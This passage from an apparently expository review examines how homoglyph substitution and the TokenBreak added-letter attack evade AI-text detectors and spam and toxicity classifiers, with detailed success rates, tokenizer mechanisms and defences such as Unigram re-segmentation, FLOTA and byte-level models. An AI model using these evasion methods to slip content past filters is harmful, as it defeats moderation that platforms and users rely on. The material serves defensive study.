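where N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity. Suppose that ten words are ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.25. The perplexity is 4. If a homoglyph splits one word into three tokens with a probability of 0.01 each, the perplexity rises to about 8.9, and the text looks more human. Having more tokens doesn't raise the perplexity by itself, because the formula takes an average. The new tokens raise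 it because they are improbable.

Creo and Pudasaini tested seven detectors on five collections of 1,000 human and 1,000 AI-written texts. They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. On academic abstracts, a 5% replacement rate lowered the score of ArguGPT, a RoBERTa detector, from 0.94 to 0. Binoculars, a statistical detector, fell more gradually, from 0.93 to 0.37 at 5% and 0.11 at 10%. The average over all detectors and collections fell from 0.64 to 0.17 at 5%, and to −0.01 when the attack replaced every letter it could.

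The researchers plotted ArguGPT's internal vectors to see why it failed. The original human and AI-written texts formed two separate groups, while the altered texts of both kinds formed a third, mixed group. The detector classified all the altered texts as human. Creanga and Dinu's detector is also based on RoBERTa, but only 13% of texts evaded it at the same 5% rate. The model type alone therefore doesn't determine how much damage an attack does.

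Replacing many letters can also push a statistical detector in the opposite direction. *Attacking Only Half the Data* shows this by adding homoglyphs to human texts as well as AI-written ones. Each detector's threshold was set to flag about 1% of unaltered human texts. Fast-DetectGPT appears twice below because its results depend on the language model it uses.

| Detector | Type | AI texts flagged, unaltered | AI texts flagged, homoglyphs | Human texts flagged, homoglyphs |
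|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | statistical | 74% | 16% | 0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | statistical | 69% | 8% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 | statistical | 38% | 61% | 70% |
| Lastde | statistical | 41% | 69% | 71% |
| RADAR | trained | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa | trained | 23% | 0% | 0% |

With homoglyphs added, two of these detectors flagged more of the AI-written texts, but they also flagged most of the human texts. This may be because dense replacement creates a regular pattern that some language models can easily predict. Across all nine detectors in the study, the AUROC for telling altered AI text from altered human text was between 0.45 and 0.68, compared with 0.72 to 0.87 for unaltered text.

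The largest test, *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), included commercial detectors. It set detection thresholds to allow a 5% false-positive rate on human text. Homoglyphs reduced the share of AI-written texts detected from 85.0% to 9.3% for Originality and from 79.6% to 37.7% for Binoculars, but barely changed it for GPTZero (66.5% to 66.2%). GPTZero may clean its input first, but outsiders can't check because its developers don't give them access to the model.

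RADAR fell only from 70.9% to 59.3%, which Dugan and colleagues credit to its adversarial training. The table above suggests that RADAR may instead have given altered texts scores high enough to pass a 5% threshold but not a 1% threshold, whether a human or an AI wrote them. Its AUROC was only 0.57 when both the human and the AI-written texts contained homoglyphs.

*Stumbling Blocks* (2024) found that two to six typing errors or homoglyphs in a text of about 120 tokens made most detectors worse than guessing. All the statistical detectors tested and some of the trained ones became much less accurate, but two trained detectors lost little accuracy. The study suggests that their newer training data helped.

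Watermarks also remained detectable after these small edits. A watermarking program steers a language model towards certain tokens, and a detector counts how many of them appear. In the version that Creo and Pudasaini tested, the preferred tokens at each position depend on the previous token. A changed token can therefore affect whether it and the next token are counted, but the rest of the text keeps its signal. At a 5% replacement rate, however, enough tokens changed that the detector's correlation was only 0.18.

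### Are homoglyphs too easy to spot?

A program can find a Cyrillic letter in an English word with a simple lookup, so the attack may only reflect a failure to clean the input. Creanga and Dinu concede that homoglyphs are easy to detect. When they replaced common lookalikes with Latin letters before tokenization, evasion fell from 41% to 2%. This is a good reason not to treat the attack as an unavoidable weakness of subword tokenizers.

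But the results for Originality and Binoculars show that capable detectors can lack this defence. Users also cannot count on other software to warn them. Wolff and Wolff noticed that the spell checker in Google Docs underlined only some of the altered words. The website of GLTR, another tool they tested, rejected many foreign characters, including Cyrillic ones, so they replaced "e" with "é" instead. The site accepted this, and its display again made the text look more human.

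A strict ban on mixed alphabets would also flag innocent text. Scientists write "β-carotene" and use Greek letters in formulas, as Creo and Pudasaini point out, and an English essay may quote Russian. Social media users often style their posts with decorative letters. Di Cristofaro describes such homoglyphs as widespread in *Data interference* (2025) and shows that they disrupt ordinary word counts. In one example, three standard tools counted between 9 and 13 words where a person would count 8.

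Some publishers may add lookalikes on purpose. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (2025) describes watermarks that use similar-looking characters. Someone who copies a passage from a watermarked document also copies the unusual letters.

A check for foreign letters inside otherwise Latin words would avoid many of these false alarms, though not all. Even a correct alarm shows only that the text contains unusual characters, not that a machine wrote it, so a teacher who treated every homoglyph as proof of cheating could accuse an innocent student.

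### Can large language models read through them?

Current chatbots can often read text containing homoglyphs, at least when the text is familiar. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop students from pasting homework questions into chatbots. Their first attempts failed because ChatGPT and Gemini could answer a well-known mathematics question even when homoglyphs replaced nearly every character and people found the question hard to read.

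The models seem to have relied partly on memory. When the team deleted an important word from the same question, the models put it back without comment. The team then changed details that a reader could not guess from the textbook version. In a familiar puzzle about an 8-gallon jug, they replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6. A person would read "6-gallon", but Gemini solved the original 8-gallon puzzle.

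More homoglyphs sometimes made the task easier for ChatGPT. When the same homoglyph of 7 replaced four digits in a sum, ChatGPT read it as π and worked out the sum correctly on that basis. When the homoglyph replaced only one digit, ChatGPT assumed that the symbol had displayed incorrectly and solved the textbook version.

The team eventually misled both chatbots on all 69 questions, in fewer than two attempts on average. They could rewrite each question and keep trying, so this is not an ordinary success rate. The smallest number of altered characters was zero, so on at least one question a chatbot went wrong without any homoglyphs.

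The test involved answering questions, not classifying messages, but it suggests where a filter built on such a model might be less reliable. The model could probably recover "lottery" from the context of a familiar sentence, but context would help much less if the homoglyph were in a price, a phone number or an unfamiliar name.

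## One added letter against three kinds of tokenizer

TokenBreak, an attack that the security company HiddenLayer published in June 2025, adds one ordinary letter to the front of selected words. TechRadar's *This cyberattack lets hackers crack AI models* gives a harmless example, in which "lottery" becomes "slottery". A simple lookup that finds Cyrillic letters in English words would miss this change. Schulz and colleagues, who developed the attack at HiddenLayer, tested it on filters with each of the three common tokenizers. Most of the spam got past a WordPiece filter, little got past a BPE filter, and none got past a Unigram filter. They concluded that the tokenizer determines whether a filter is vulnerable. The way the tokenizers split words explains part of this result, but probably not all of it.

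### Results for spam and toxic comments

The comparison covers six public classifiers, one for each combination of task and tokenizer. Schulz and colleagues gave each classifier 1,000 samples and counted an attack as successful only when the classifier detected the original message but missed the altered one.

| Tokenizer | Attack success rate, spam | Attack success rate, toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
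| WordPiece | 78.93% | 76.05% |
| BPE | 4.28% | 25.26% |
| Unigram | 0% | 0% |

If each of the three spam filters had caught 900 messages before the attack, then at these rates the WordPiece filter would still catch about 190 of them, the BPE filter about 861 and the Unigram filter all 900.

Testing more messages would probably not change these figures much. For example, if the Unigram spam filter detected nearly all 1,000 originals, a result of zero puts its true failure rate below about 0.3%. The choice of models is a much larger source of uncertainty. Among the two BPE classifiers, the attack worked six times as often on toxic comments as on spam. With only one classifier for each combination, there is no way to tell how a different BPE spam filter would have done.

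The attack also changes the start of the word, which Pruthi and colleagues had left alone to keep words readable. *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025), HiddenLayer's summary of the work, describes the altered spam and comments as clearly readable but reports no test with readers. That description is probably right when only a few words are altered, since the original word remains intact after the added letter. A short message with many altered words would look strange, and a recipient who notices may be less likely to trust it.

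### Where the added letter ends up

Because WordPiece matches from the left, the added letter can become part of a new first piece, as in "slot" and "tery". WordPiece can also split the original word even when it separates the added part correctly. Gow-Smith, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2022) give examples from BERT's vocabulary in *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces*. BERT's tokenizer keeps "true" and "estimate" whole, but splits "untrue" into "un", "tr" and "ue", and "overestimate" into "over", "est" and "imate". It separates the prefix correctly in both cases, but BERT's vocabulary has no entry for "true" or "estimate" as a piece that continues a word. A spam word with an added letter may therefore be split even if the letter becomes its own token.

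Evans and colleagues also attribute BPE's failures to cutting from the beginning of the word, but BPE applies its merges in the order it learned them, not from left to right. *Greed is All You Need* (Uzan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Ultramodern". An early merge joins the "a" of "ultra" to the "m" of "modern", so BPE breaks up both words, producing "Ul", "tr", "am", "od" and "ern". Taking the longest match from the left with the same vocabulary keeps them whole, as "Ultra" and "modern". An added letter does similar damage if an early merge attaches it to the letters that follow.

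Unigram compares whole segmentations, so it can output the added letter and the original word as two pieces. This works particularly well when the attacker adds the letter at the front, because the original word stays intact. If the attacker changed a letter in the middle, no tokenizer could output the original word, because the text would no longer contain it.

Unigram makes mistakes even at the front of a word. The Unigram tokenizer that Gow-Smith and colleagues trained kept "equal" whole but cut "unequal" into "un", "e" and "qual". The one in the comparison by Uzan and colleagues cut "Unprecedented" into "U" and "nprecedented", because the second fragment had remained in its vocabulary.

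Researchers have measured how often tokenizers make such mistakes on ordinary English words. Gow-Smith and colleagues trained the three tokenizers on Wikipedia text, compared their cuts with the correct divisions into prefixes, stems and suffixes, and scored each tokenizer by F1 on where it cuts. Hofmann, Schütze and Pierrehumbert (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Method to Mitigate und es ira ble Properties*, tested the existing tokenizers of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. For each one, they took about 11,000 complex words that it could have cut correctly with its own vocabulary, and checked whether the longest piece was the stem.

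| Tokenizer | F1, words with a prefix | F1, words with a suffix | Stem kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 32.2% | 53.4% | 79.7% |
| BPE | 40.2% | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| Unigram | 63.6% | 60.5% | 84.5% |

An added letter resembles a very short prefix, so the first column, which covers prefixed words, is the closest to TokenBreak. The tokenizers rank in the same order there as they did under the attack, with WordPiece worst and Unigram best. But WordPiece and BPE are only 8 points apart in that column, whereas the attack succeeded 18 times as often against the WordPiece spam filter as against the BPE one. In the last column, which also includes suffixes and compounds, BPE loses more stems than WordPiece.

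Uzan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the cutting rule separately from the vocabulary. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct divisions, BPE scored 0.63 and Unigram 0.91. Keeping BPE's vocabulary but taking the longest match from the left raised its score to 0.86, closing about four fifths of the gap. WordPiece, which cuts this way by default, scored 0.85. Cutting from the left is therefore generally a good rule for English, where many complex words start with the stem and end with a suffix, but it is weakest at the front of a word, where TokenBreak adds its letter.

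These measurements support HiddenLayer's explanation of why Unigram does better, but they don't explain why the BPE spam filter did nearly as well. In Evans and colleagues' worked example, WordPiece and BPE both split the telling word into three pieces. If BPE often splits such words, the BPE spam filter must have recognized most of the altered messages in some other way. It may have learned to associate the fragments with spam, or it may have relied on more of the words in each message, so that the unaltered ones were enough.

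### Tokenizer or model?

Evans and colleagues state that the "root cause lies in the tokenizer". They had tried the attack on many public classifiers, and the only common feature they found among the resistant ones was a Unigram tokenizer. After that, they could predict from a model's family whether the attack would work. It always worked on versions of DistilBERT, the smaller relative of BERT, and never on versions of DeBERTa-v2 or DeBERTa-v3, two later models from Microsoft.

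Correct predictions are better evidence than an explanation found afterwards, although the post doesn't give the number of models. But the predictions were about model families, whose members share not only a tokenizer but also a network design and usually the same initial training on a large body of text. DistilBERT may be easy to fool partly because it is small. The only families in HiddenLayer's list with Unigram tokenizers are DeBERTa-v2 and DeBERTa-v3, so the list cannot separate the effect of Unigram from the effects of those models' other features.

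Two other models could help separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the network and its training. According to Gow-Smith and colleagues, the original DeBERTa has a byte-level BPE tokenizer, like RoBERTa, while ALBERT, a compact model closely related to BERT, has a Unigram tokenizer. If the attack worked on classifiers built from the original DeBERTa but not on those built from ALBERT, HiddenLayer's conclusion would be much stronger. The opposite result would suggest that the network or its training was responsible. HiddenLayer's list includes neither model. DeBERTa's tokenizer also differs between versions, so a developer who wants a Unigram tokenizer has to check a model's exact version as well as its name.

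*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) ran a cleaner test, using language models that differed only in their tokenizer. Given English text with typing errors and similar noise, the model with the WordPiece tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, lost 18% of its accuracy. The loss was 14% with GPT-2's BPE tokenizer and 12% with the Unigram tokenizer of XGLM, another multilingual model. With other BPE tokenizers it ranged from 11% to 19%, so these results don't establish a ranking of the three types. The noise wasn't chosen to fool a particular model, so the figures aren't directly comparable with attack success rates. Still, the differences are far smaller than in TokenBreak, which suggests that the tokenizer accounts for only part of the gap between HiddenLayer's classifiers.

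No other team appears to have repeated HiddenLayer's comparison with several classifiers per tokenizer. The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since the post promotes its product that identifies a model's family. This is no reason to doubt the measured rates, but it makes an independent test more useful.

Evans and colleagues recommend choosing models with Unigram tokenizers. Their evidence supports this as protection against a letter added at the front of a word, but other edits have succeeded against Unigram-based filters. Choosing a DeBERTa model doesn't give general protection either. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, lookalike letters multiplied DeBERTa's token count by 4.12, compared with 4.00 for RoBERTa and 3.40 for BERT. None of the three produced any unknown tokens, so a filter that checked only for those would have missed the substitutions.

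### Giving a classifier Unigram's cuts

A developer who already has a WordPiece or BPE classifier may not want to train a new one. Schulz and colleagues tested a defence that leaves the classifier as it is and changes only how its input is cut:

1. A Unigram tokenizer cuts the message.
2. A program maps each piece to the matching entry in the classifier's own vocabulary.
3. The classifier receives those entries and gives its verdict as usual.

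If this works as intended, "slottery" becomes "s" and "lottery", and the classifier receives its own token for "lottery" instead of the tokens for "slot" and "tery".

| Task and tokenizer | Attack success without the defence | With the defence | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, WordPiece | 78.93% | 29.74% | 62% |
| Toxic comments, WordPiece | 76.05% | 22.93% | 70% |
| Spam, BPE | 4.28% | 4.08% | 5% |
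| Toxic comments, BPE | 25.26% | 18.88% | 25% |

The defence prevented well over half of the successful attacks on the WordPiece classifiers. Since it changed only the tokens the network received, this is good evidence that re-segmentation caused many of those successes. But the attack still succeeded on more than a fifth of the messages, and the BPE spam filter improved by only 0.2 points, or two messages at most.

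One likely reason is that the two vocabularies differ. Unigram may output a piece that isn't in the classifier's vocabulary. The program then has to split the piece again or replace it with the unknown token, so the word may still be lost.

The same letters can also have two entries. Gow-Smith and colleagues point out that BERT cuts "beatable" into "beat" and "able", and "unbeatable" into "un", "beat" and "able". The cuts are sensible, but "beat" has the number 3786 at the start of a word and 19442 inside one. A translation program therefore has to choose between the two kinds of entry for "lottery" when it follows an added "s". The entry for the inside of a word may not exist, or may have a poorly trained vector. The entry for the start of a word has a better vector, but the classifier then receives two words, "s lottery", where the message had one.

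Gow-Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by making every space a separate token, so that a word has the same entry wherever it appears. This also improved how words were split, raising the F1 score on prefixed words from 40.2% to 55.4% for BPE and from 63.6% to 67.4% for Unigram, but Unigram's score on suffixed words fell from 60.5% to 53.9%. The change also requires training a new model from scratch, which the translation defence is meant to avoid.

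Even a perfect translation would pass on Unigram's mistakes and leave the stray letter in the input. The classifier was trained on text split by its original tokenizer, so it has rarely or never seen the resulting sequence of tokens. The translation also applies to unaltered messages. If Unigram splits some of their words differently from the original tokenizer, the classifier may make new errors on ordinary mail, which a developer would need to measure before using the defence.

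The BPE filter improved less, which fits the idea that its tokenizer caused less of the damage. Some of the spam that got past it may already have been so close to the threshold that any change to the text was enough to let it through. Restoring the word while leaving the added letter in place would not reliably help the filter catch these messages.

Results for the defended classifiers are also a rough check on HiddenLayer's conclusion. With the defence, a Unigram tokenizer splits the text for both spam filters, yet the attack still succeeded about seven times as often against the WordPiece filter as against the other (29.74% versus 4.08%). Because the same rule splits the text for both, the remaining difference must come from how well the pieces map to each vocabulary or from the classifiers themselves.

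### Better cuts from the classifier's own vocabulary

FLOTA, a method from Hofmann and colleagues, needs no translation because it uses the model's existing vocabulary. It finds the longest vocabulary piece anywhere in a word, keeps it, and repeats the search on the remaining letters until it has used them all or reached a set number of pieces. WordPiece cuts "undesirable" into "und", "es", "ira" and "ble", while FLOTA first finds "desirable" and then "un". If the vocabulary has a usable entry for "lottery", FLOTA would find it inside "slottery" before "slot", because "lottery" is longer. With a limit of one piece per word, it would also drop the added "s".

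On the complex words described above, FLOTA raised the share of stems kept whole from 79.7% to 87.6% for BERT, from 67.4% to 84.5% for GPT-2, and from 84.5% to 90.0% for XLNet. Hofmann and colleagues tested missing spaces, which defeated many of the early abuse filters, but not added letters. Their classifiers sorted scientific paper titles by subject, and for the test they removed the space between neighbouring words 30% of the time. On the larger set of titles, BERT's F1 score fell from 0.659 to 0.554 with its usual tokenizer, but only from 0.661 to 0.632 with FLOTA.

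These classifiers had an advantage over HiddenLayer's because Hofmann and colleagues used FLOTA when training them for the task as well as in the test, so they had already been trained on text split this way. However, FLOTA can discard suffixes when the limit on pieces is low. This matters little for recognizing the topic of a title but could matter where grammar changes the meaning.

Another option is to train the model on different splits of the same word. BPE dropout, which Uzan and colleagues include in their comparison, applies each possible merge only with a certain probability. Rare pieces then appear more often in training, so the model learns better vectors for them. *Subword Regularization*, Kudo's paper on Unigram, had the same aim. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that language models trained on varied splits became less sensitive to re-segmentation.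 The attacks in that paper split the same text differently, but a spammer can influence the split only by changing the text. A model trained on several splits of "lottery" must still handle the extra letter in "slottery".

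## What changes when the tokenizer changes

HiddenLayer's comparison could not fully separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the model. In August 2026, Tao and colleagues at Amazon instead measured how much random noise changes a model's tokens and how much it changes the model's output. They tested 18 large language models and nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector so that a program can compare meanings. Character noise replaced characters with random ones at a set rate, and word noise deleted whole words at a set rate.

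### Counting the tokens that an edit changes

Token-edit distance is the Levenshtein distance between two sequences of tokens instead of characters, divided by the length of the original:

token-edit distance = (fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original sequence into the new one) / (number of tokens in the original).

Suppose that "You won the lottery" is four tokens, and that the tokenizers split "slottery" as in the earlier example:

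| Change | New tokens | Token edits | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lottery" deleted | You, won, the | 1 | 0.25 |
| "slottery", WordPiece or BPE | You, won, the, slot, tery | 2 | 0.50 |
| "slottery", Unigram | You, won, the, s, lottery | 1 | 0.25 |

The distance measure counts changed tokens but does not account for their meaning. Deleting "lottery" therefore gives the same distance as Unigram's split of "slottery", although only the deletion removes the informative word from the classifier's input.

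Tao and colleagues calculated the distance for five tokenizers at a noise rate of 10%:

| Tokenizer | Word noise | Character noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| Unigram (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| BPE (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| BPE (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| BPE (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

The ratio falls towards 4 at higher rates, so character noise disturbs the tokens 4 to 10 times as much as word noise at the same rate. But character noise also affects more words at the same rate. At 10%, it damages about four in ten five-letter words, as with the lookalike letters earlier, while word noise deletes one word in ten. Per edit, changing one character alters 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and deleting one word alters 1.0 to 1.7, a ratio of roughly two or three. This per-edit ratio is more relevant to an attacker who edits only a few words.

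### How much models differ under noise

The nine embedding models rated how similar two sentences are and were scored on how well their ratings agreed with human ratings. With 10% of the words missing, they kept between 87% and 89% of their score on unaltered text. With 10% of the characters replaced, they kept between 51% and 63%.

Tao and colleagues summarized these differences with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across models divided by the mean. Across all noise levels, it averaged 2.2% for word noise and 14.2% for character noise. With 30% of the words missing, the models had lost almost as much as with 10% of the characters replaced, yet they all still kept between 63% and 65%. The size of the loss therefore doesn't explain the gap, although a larger loss does leave more room for models to differ.

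Under character noise, models that shared a tokenizer differed from each other by 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another, roughly half the variation seen without a shared tokenizer. The tokenizer may not be the only cause, because these models had other things in common. For example, five of the nine are built on BERT.

A further experiment directly varied the damage to the tokens while keeping the share of corrupted characters fixed. The team grouped the errors into longer runs, so they fell on fewer words. As the runs grew from 1 to 12 characters, token-edit distance fell from 0.73 to 0.36 and the variation between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

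However, token-edit distance does not reliably rank individual models by robustness. The Unigram tokenizer had the highest distance under character noise, yet the score of GTR-T5, the model that uses it, fell more slowly than those of the other eight models. Tao and colleagues also found that, at the same token-edit distance, deleting a word moved a sentence's vector about three times as far as misspelling one. The effect depends on both how many tokens change and whether the remaining tokens still carry the meaning.

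Unigram's success against a letter added to the front of an English word doesn't carry over to every edit or language. *SuTRA* (Rathore, Gole and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the tokens of 10,000 Hindi words overlapped before and after small spelling changes, where 1 means identical. Unigram had the lowest overlap at 0.36, compared with 0.39 for BPE and 0.41 for WordPiece. The paper's own tokenizer discourages merges across the boundary between a word's root and its endings, and the spelling changes almost never altered its tokens for the root.

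### A model that reads characters

CANINE is a language model that treats every character as a token, so replacing one character changes exactly one token. Tao and colleagues gave CANINE and three subword models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) the same additional training. With 10% of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, and the subword models kept 49% to 55%. With words missing, all four kept 85% to 90%. CANINE's advantage appeared only under the noise that changes how subword models split words. The four models had different designs and initial training, so the tokenizer may not account for the whole difference.

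Training on noisy text helped less. A BERT model kept 59% of its score when its training included misspelled sentences, compared with 52% without them.

CANINE's result seems to contradict the 2019 test by Pruthi and colleagues, in which one chosen letter per review cut a character-only model's accuracy from 70.3% to 32.6%. But random noise measures the average effect of an edit, while a search measures the worst effect. Suppose that an attacker can choose among N edits and that each has an independent probability q of changing the verdict. A random edit succeeds with probability q, and a search through all of them succeeds with probability

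1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If a random edit succeeds 1% of the time, a search that tries 200 edits succeeds 87% of the time, assuming the edits are independent. Real edits to the same word are not independent, so the exact figure would differ, but a search would still do at least as well as a random choice. The 2019 model was also smaller and older than CANINE, which may account for some of the difference.

A developer can use the random figure to estimate how a filter will treat honest people who make typing errors. The worst-case figure applies to an attacker who can test many versions of a message. The figure for a spammer who gets little feedback falls between the two.

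### The cost of reading bytes

Byte-level models read text as individual bytes. ByT5, a byte-level relative of T5, has a vocabulary of only 259 entries. An edit can't change how a byte-level model splits a word, because the model doesn't group bytes into larger tokens.

The drawback of byte-level models is that they must process longer sequences. In an experiment by Hwang, Wang and Gu (*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, 2025), a GPT-2 token covered 4.6 bytes on average, so a byte-level model had to process 4.6 times as many units. To keep computation equal, they gave their plain byte-level model 210 million parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the subword model 760 million. The byte-level model averaged 44.1% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 53.3% for the subword model. A byte-level version with twice the computation reached only 44.3%.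 *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) also describes this gap as consistent.

The plain byte-level model was no more accurate on noisy text either. Hwang and colleagues altered the text of HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the best of four endings for a passage, in five ways. The byte-level model averaged 30.7% on the altered text and the subword model 30.9%. The byte-level model kept a larger share of its advantage over guessing, 37% against 20%, but only because its advantage on clean text was smaller. CANINE's 70% is also a share of its own clean score, so a developer comparing filters needs the absolute scores too.

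Altıntaş and colleagues compared 14 models that differ only in their tokenizer, including one with ByT5's tokenizer, which splits text into bytes. That model lost 4% of its accuracy on English questions with spelling mistakes, compared with an average loss of 11%. On a broader mix of English noise, such as typing errors and misread scans, it lost 14%, close to the average of 15%. On text written in decorative Unicode letters, it lost 53%, the same as the average. Splitting text into bytes helped with misspellings but not with unusual characters, whose bytes have little in common with those of ordinary letters.

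The model with ByT5's tokenizer also trained on less text. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer and 471 with the tokenizer of Gemma 2, a Google model. When the team retrained four models on equal amounts of text, they found that the amount of text didn't explain the differences in robustness.

The most robust tokenizer in that comparison, TokenMonster, uses subwords. Its average loss across all kinds of change was 17%, against 22% for ByT5. It looks ahead before choosing a split, and it uses the same entry for a word whether or not a space comes before it. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains the result. However, TokenMonster's model was less accurate on unaltered questions.

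### Models that learn where to split

Newer designs read bytes but learn to group them, which shortens the sequence without a fixed vocabulary. The model that Google introduced for Perspective in 2022 already worked on this principle. The design of Hwang and colleagues, H-Net, works as follows:

1. A small network reads the bytes and produces a vector for each.
2. The model compares each vector with the one before it and calculates the probability that a new segment starts there.
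3. Where the probability is at least one half, it starts a new segment and passes that byte's vector to a much larger main network.
4. Another small network combines the main network's output with the byte vectors to predict the next byte.

The probability of a boundary at position t is

pₜ = ½ × (1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁)),

where q and k are learned transformations of the two neighbouring vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, which gives a probability of 0, and −1 if they point in opposite directions, which gives 1. Training adjusts the boundaries along with the rest of the model. Segments came out at 4.7 to 4.8 bytes, about the length of a GPT-2 token. A two-stage version repeats the process and groups the segments into larger ones.

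The table compares the larger two-stage H-Net with a subword model on HellaSwag. Both used the same amount of compute, and neither was trained on altered text.

| Text | Subword model | H-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| Letters spaced out | 31.6% | 31.1% |
| Letters dropped | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Letters repeated | 28.5% | 33.0% |
| Random capitals | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| All capitals | 43.0% | 61.7% |
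| **Average, altered text** | **32.3%** | **40.9%** |

H-Net's average is 8.6 points higher, but four fifths of that comes from the two rows with capital letters. A filter can get the same protection by converting its input to lower case, as some versions of BERT do. H-Net leads by 4 to 4.5 points when letters are dropped or repeated, about the same as on unaltered text. Both models score close to the 25% expected from guessing when the letters are spaced out.

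When Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces from a passage, H-Net often still placed boundaries between the words. This would help against space removal, an attack that broke many early abuse filters. But H-Net's boundaries depend on the text, so an edit can move them. The two-stage version puts many of them at the first few characters of a word, where the added-letter attack makes its change. Hwang and colleagues did not test any edits chosen by an attacker.

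A developer also has to train such a model from scratch or convert an existing one. The two-stage H-Net overtook the subword model after 30 billion bytes of training text, while other versions needed 100 to 200 billion. *Bolmo* (2025) describes converting Olmo 3, an open subword model, into a byte-level model that far outperformed the original on questions about the characters in words. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) reports that converted one-stage H-Nets resisted character noise well and that two-stage ones were less resistant, especially when the letters were spaced out. But the two-stage version had the higher average in the test by Hwang and colleagues.

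Other results from 2026 point the same way, but the gains are small:

- *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) adjusted how H-Net chooses its segments and raised its average under five kinds of noise from 30.8% to 31.6%. Subword Llama 3.2 models did clearly worse.
- *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports 29.00% for a new byte-level design and 27.73% for a standard one, averaged over clean and noisy HellaSwag questions. With guessing at 25%, such scores say little about either model.
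- *KOMBO* (2026) tested Korean models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, with up to 40% typing errors. Subword models were highly vulnerable, while models that read characters or parts of characters declined gradually.

### Training on random splits

Another approach keeps the subword vocabulary but varies how the tokenizer splits each word during training. Kudo's subword regularization draws a new split each time the model meets the text. If P(x) is the probability that Unigram gives to a split x, the method draws x with probability

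P(x)^α / (the sum of P(x′)^α over the splits x′ under consideration).

Setting α below 1 makes rare splits more common. In the earlier example, "s" + "lottery" was about 1,100 times as probable as "slot" + "tery". With α at 0.2, it is only about four times as probable, so if these were the only two options, the model would receive the rarer split about one time in five.

With BPE-dropout, described earlier, the model receives "lot" + "tery" whenever the tokenizer skips the last merge in "lottery". A newer method, StochasTok, works with any tokenizer. It takes the finished tokens and repeatedly splits a random one into two smaller vocabulary entries.

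The example also shows a limit of these methods. A classifier trained on "lot" + "tery" can learn that "tery" may be part of "lottery", which would help it with "slot" + "tery". But no split of "lottery" produces "slot", so "slot" can still mislead the classifier.

The April 2026 study *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* measured how different splits of the same text affect a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on puzzles about the letters in words. The model answered 94.0% correctly with the usual splits and 64.2% with random ones. A search for the most damaging splits lowered accuracy to 6.1%. The model and text were the same in both tests, so the difference shows how much more damaging searched splits can be than random ones.

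The researchers then trained the model on random splits, drawn so that all splits with the same number of cuts were equally likely. After this training, random splits at test time lowered its accuracy by at most 4.8 points, and it still answered 69.6% correctly under the search. Its accuracy with the usual splits hardly changed, and it was no slower to run. StochasTok protected less well against the search. It can't produce every split, because each step has to divide a token into two vocabulary entries. For example, it can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary.

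Letter puzzles depend unusually heavily on how the tokenizer splits words. On six ordinary benchmarks, random splits lowered a larger Llama model's scores by only 1.9 to 7.4 points. These tests changed the splits but left the text the same. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) reports that training one model with several vocabulary sizes, which split the same text more or less finely, was enough by itself to make the model more robust to typing errors.

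Developers can also change the tokenizer of an existing model. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed leftover BPE pieces such as "includ", which made up 4% to 10% of the English vocabularies studied. Without retraining, this reduced the points a Qwen3 model lost on misspelled questions from 1.78 to 0.82. The model card that accompanies Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) mentions a modified tokenizer in the company's input filter, meant to resist fragmented tokens and inserted spaces, but does not measure its effect separately.

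### Large language models as classifiers

A developer could instead ask a large language model to classify each message, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. All 18 language models that Tao and colleagues tested use BPE, so an edit re-segments words for them as well. How much a larger model helps depends on how well it handles the fragments.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, split the unaltered text of school mathematics problems into single characters. Accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, but from 58.9% to 24.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model. So large models can read heavily fragmented text, at least if the fragments are single characters.

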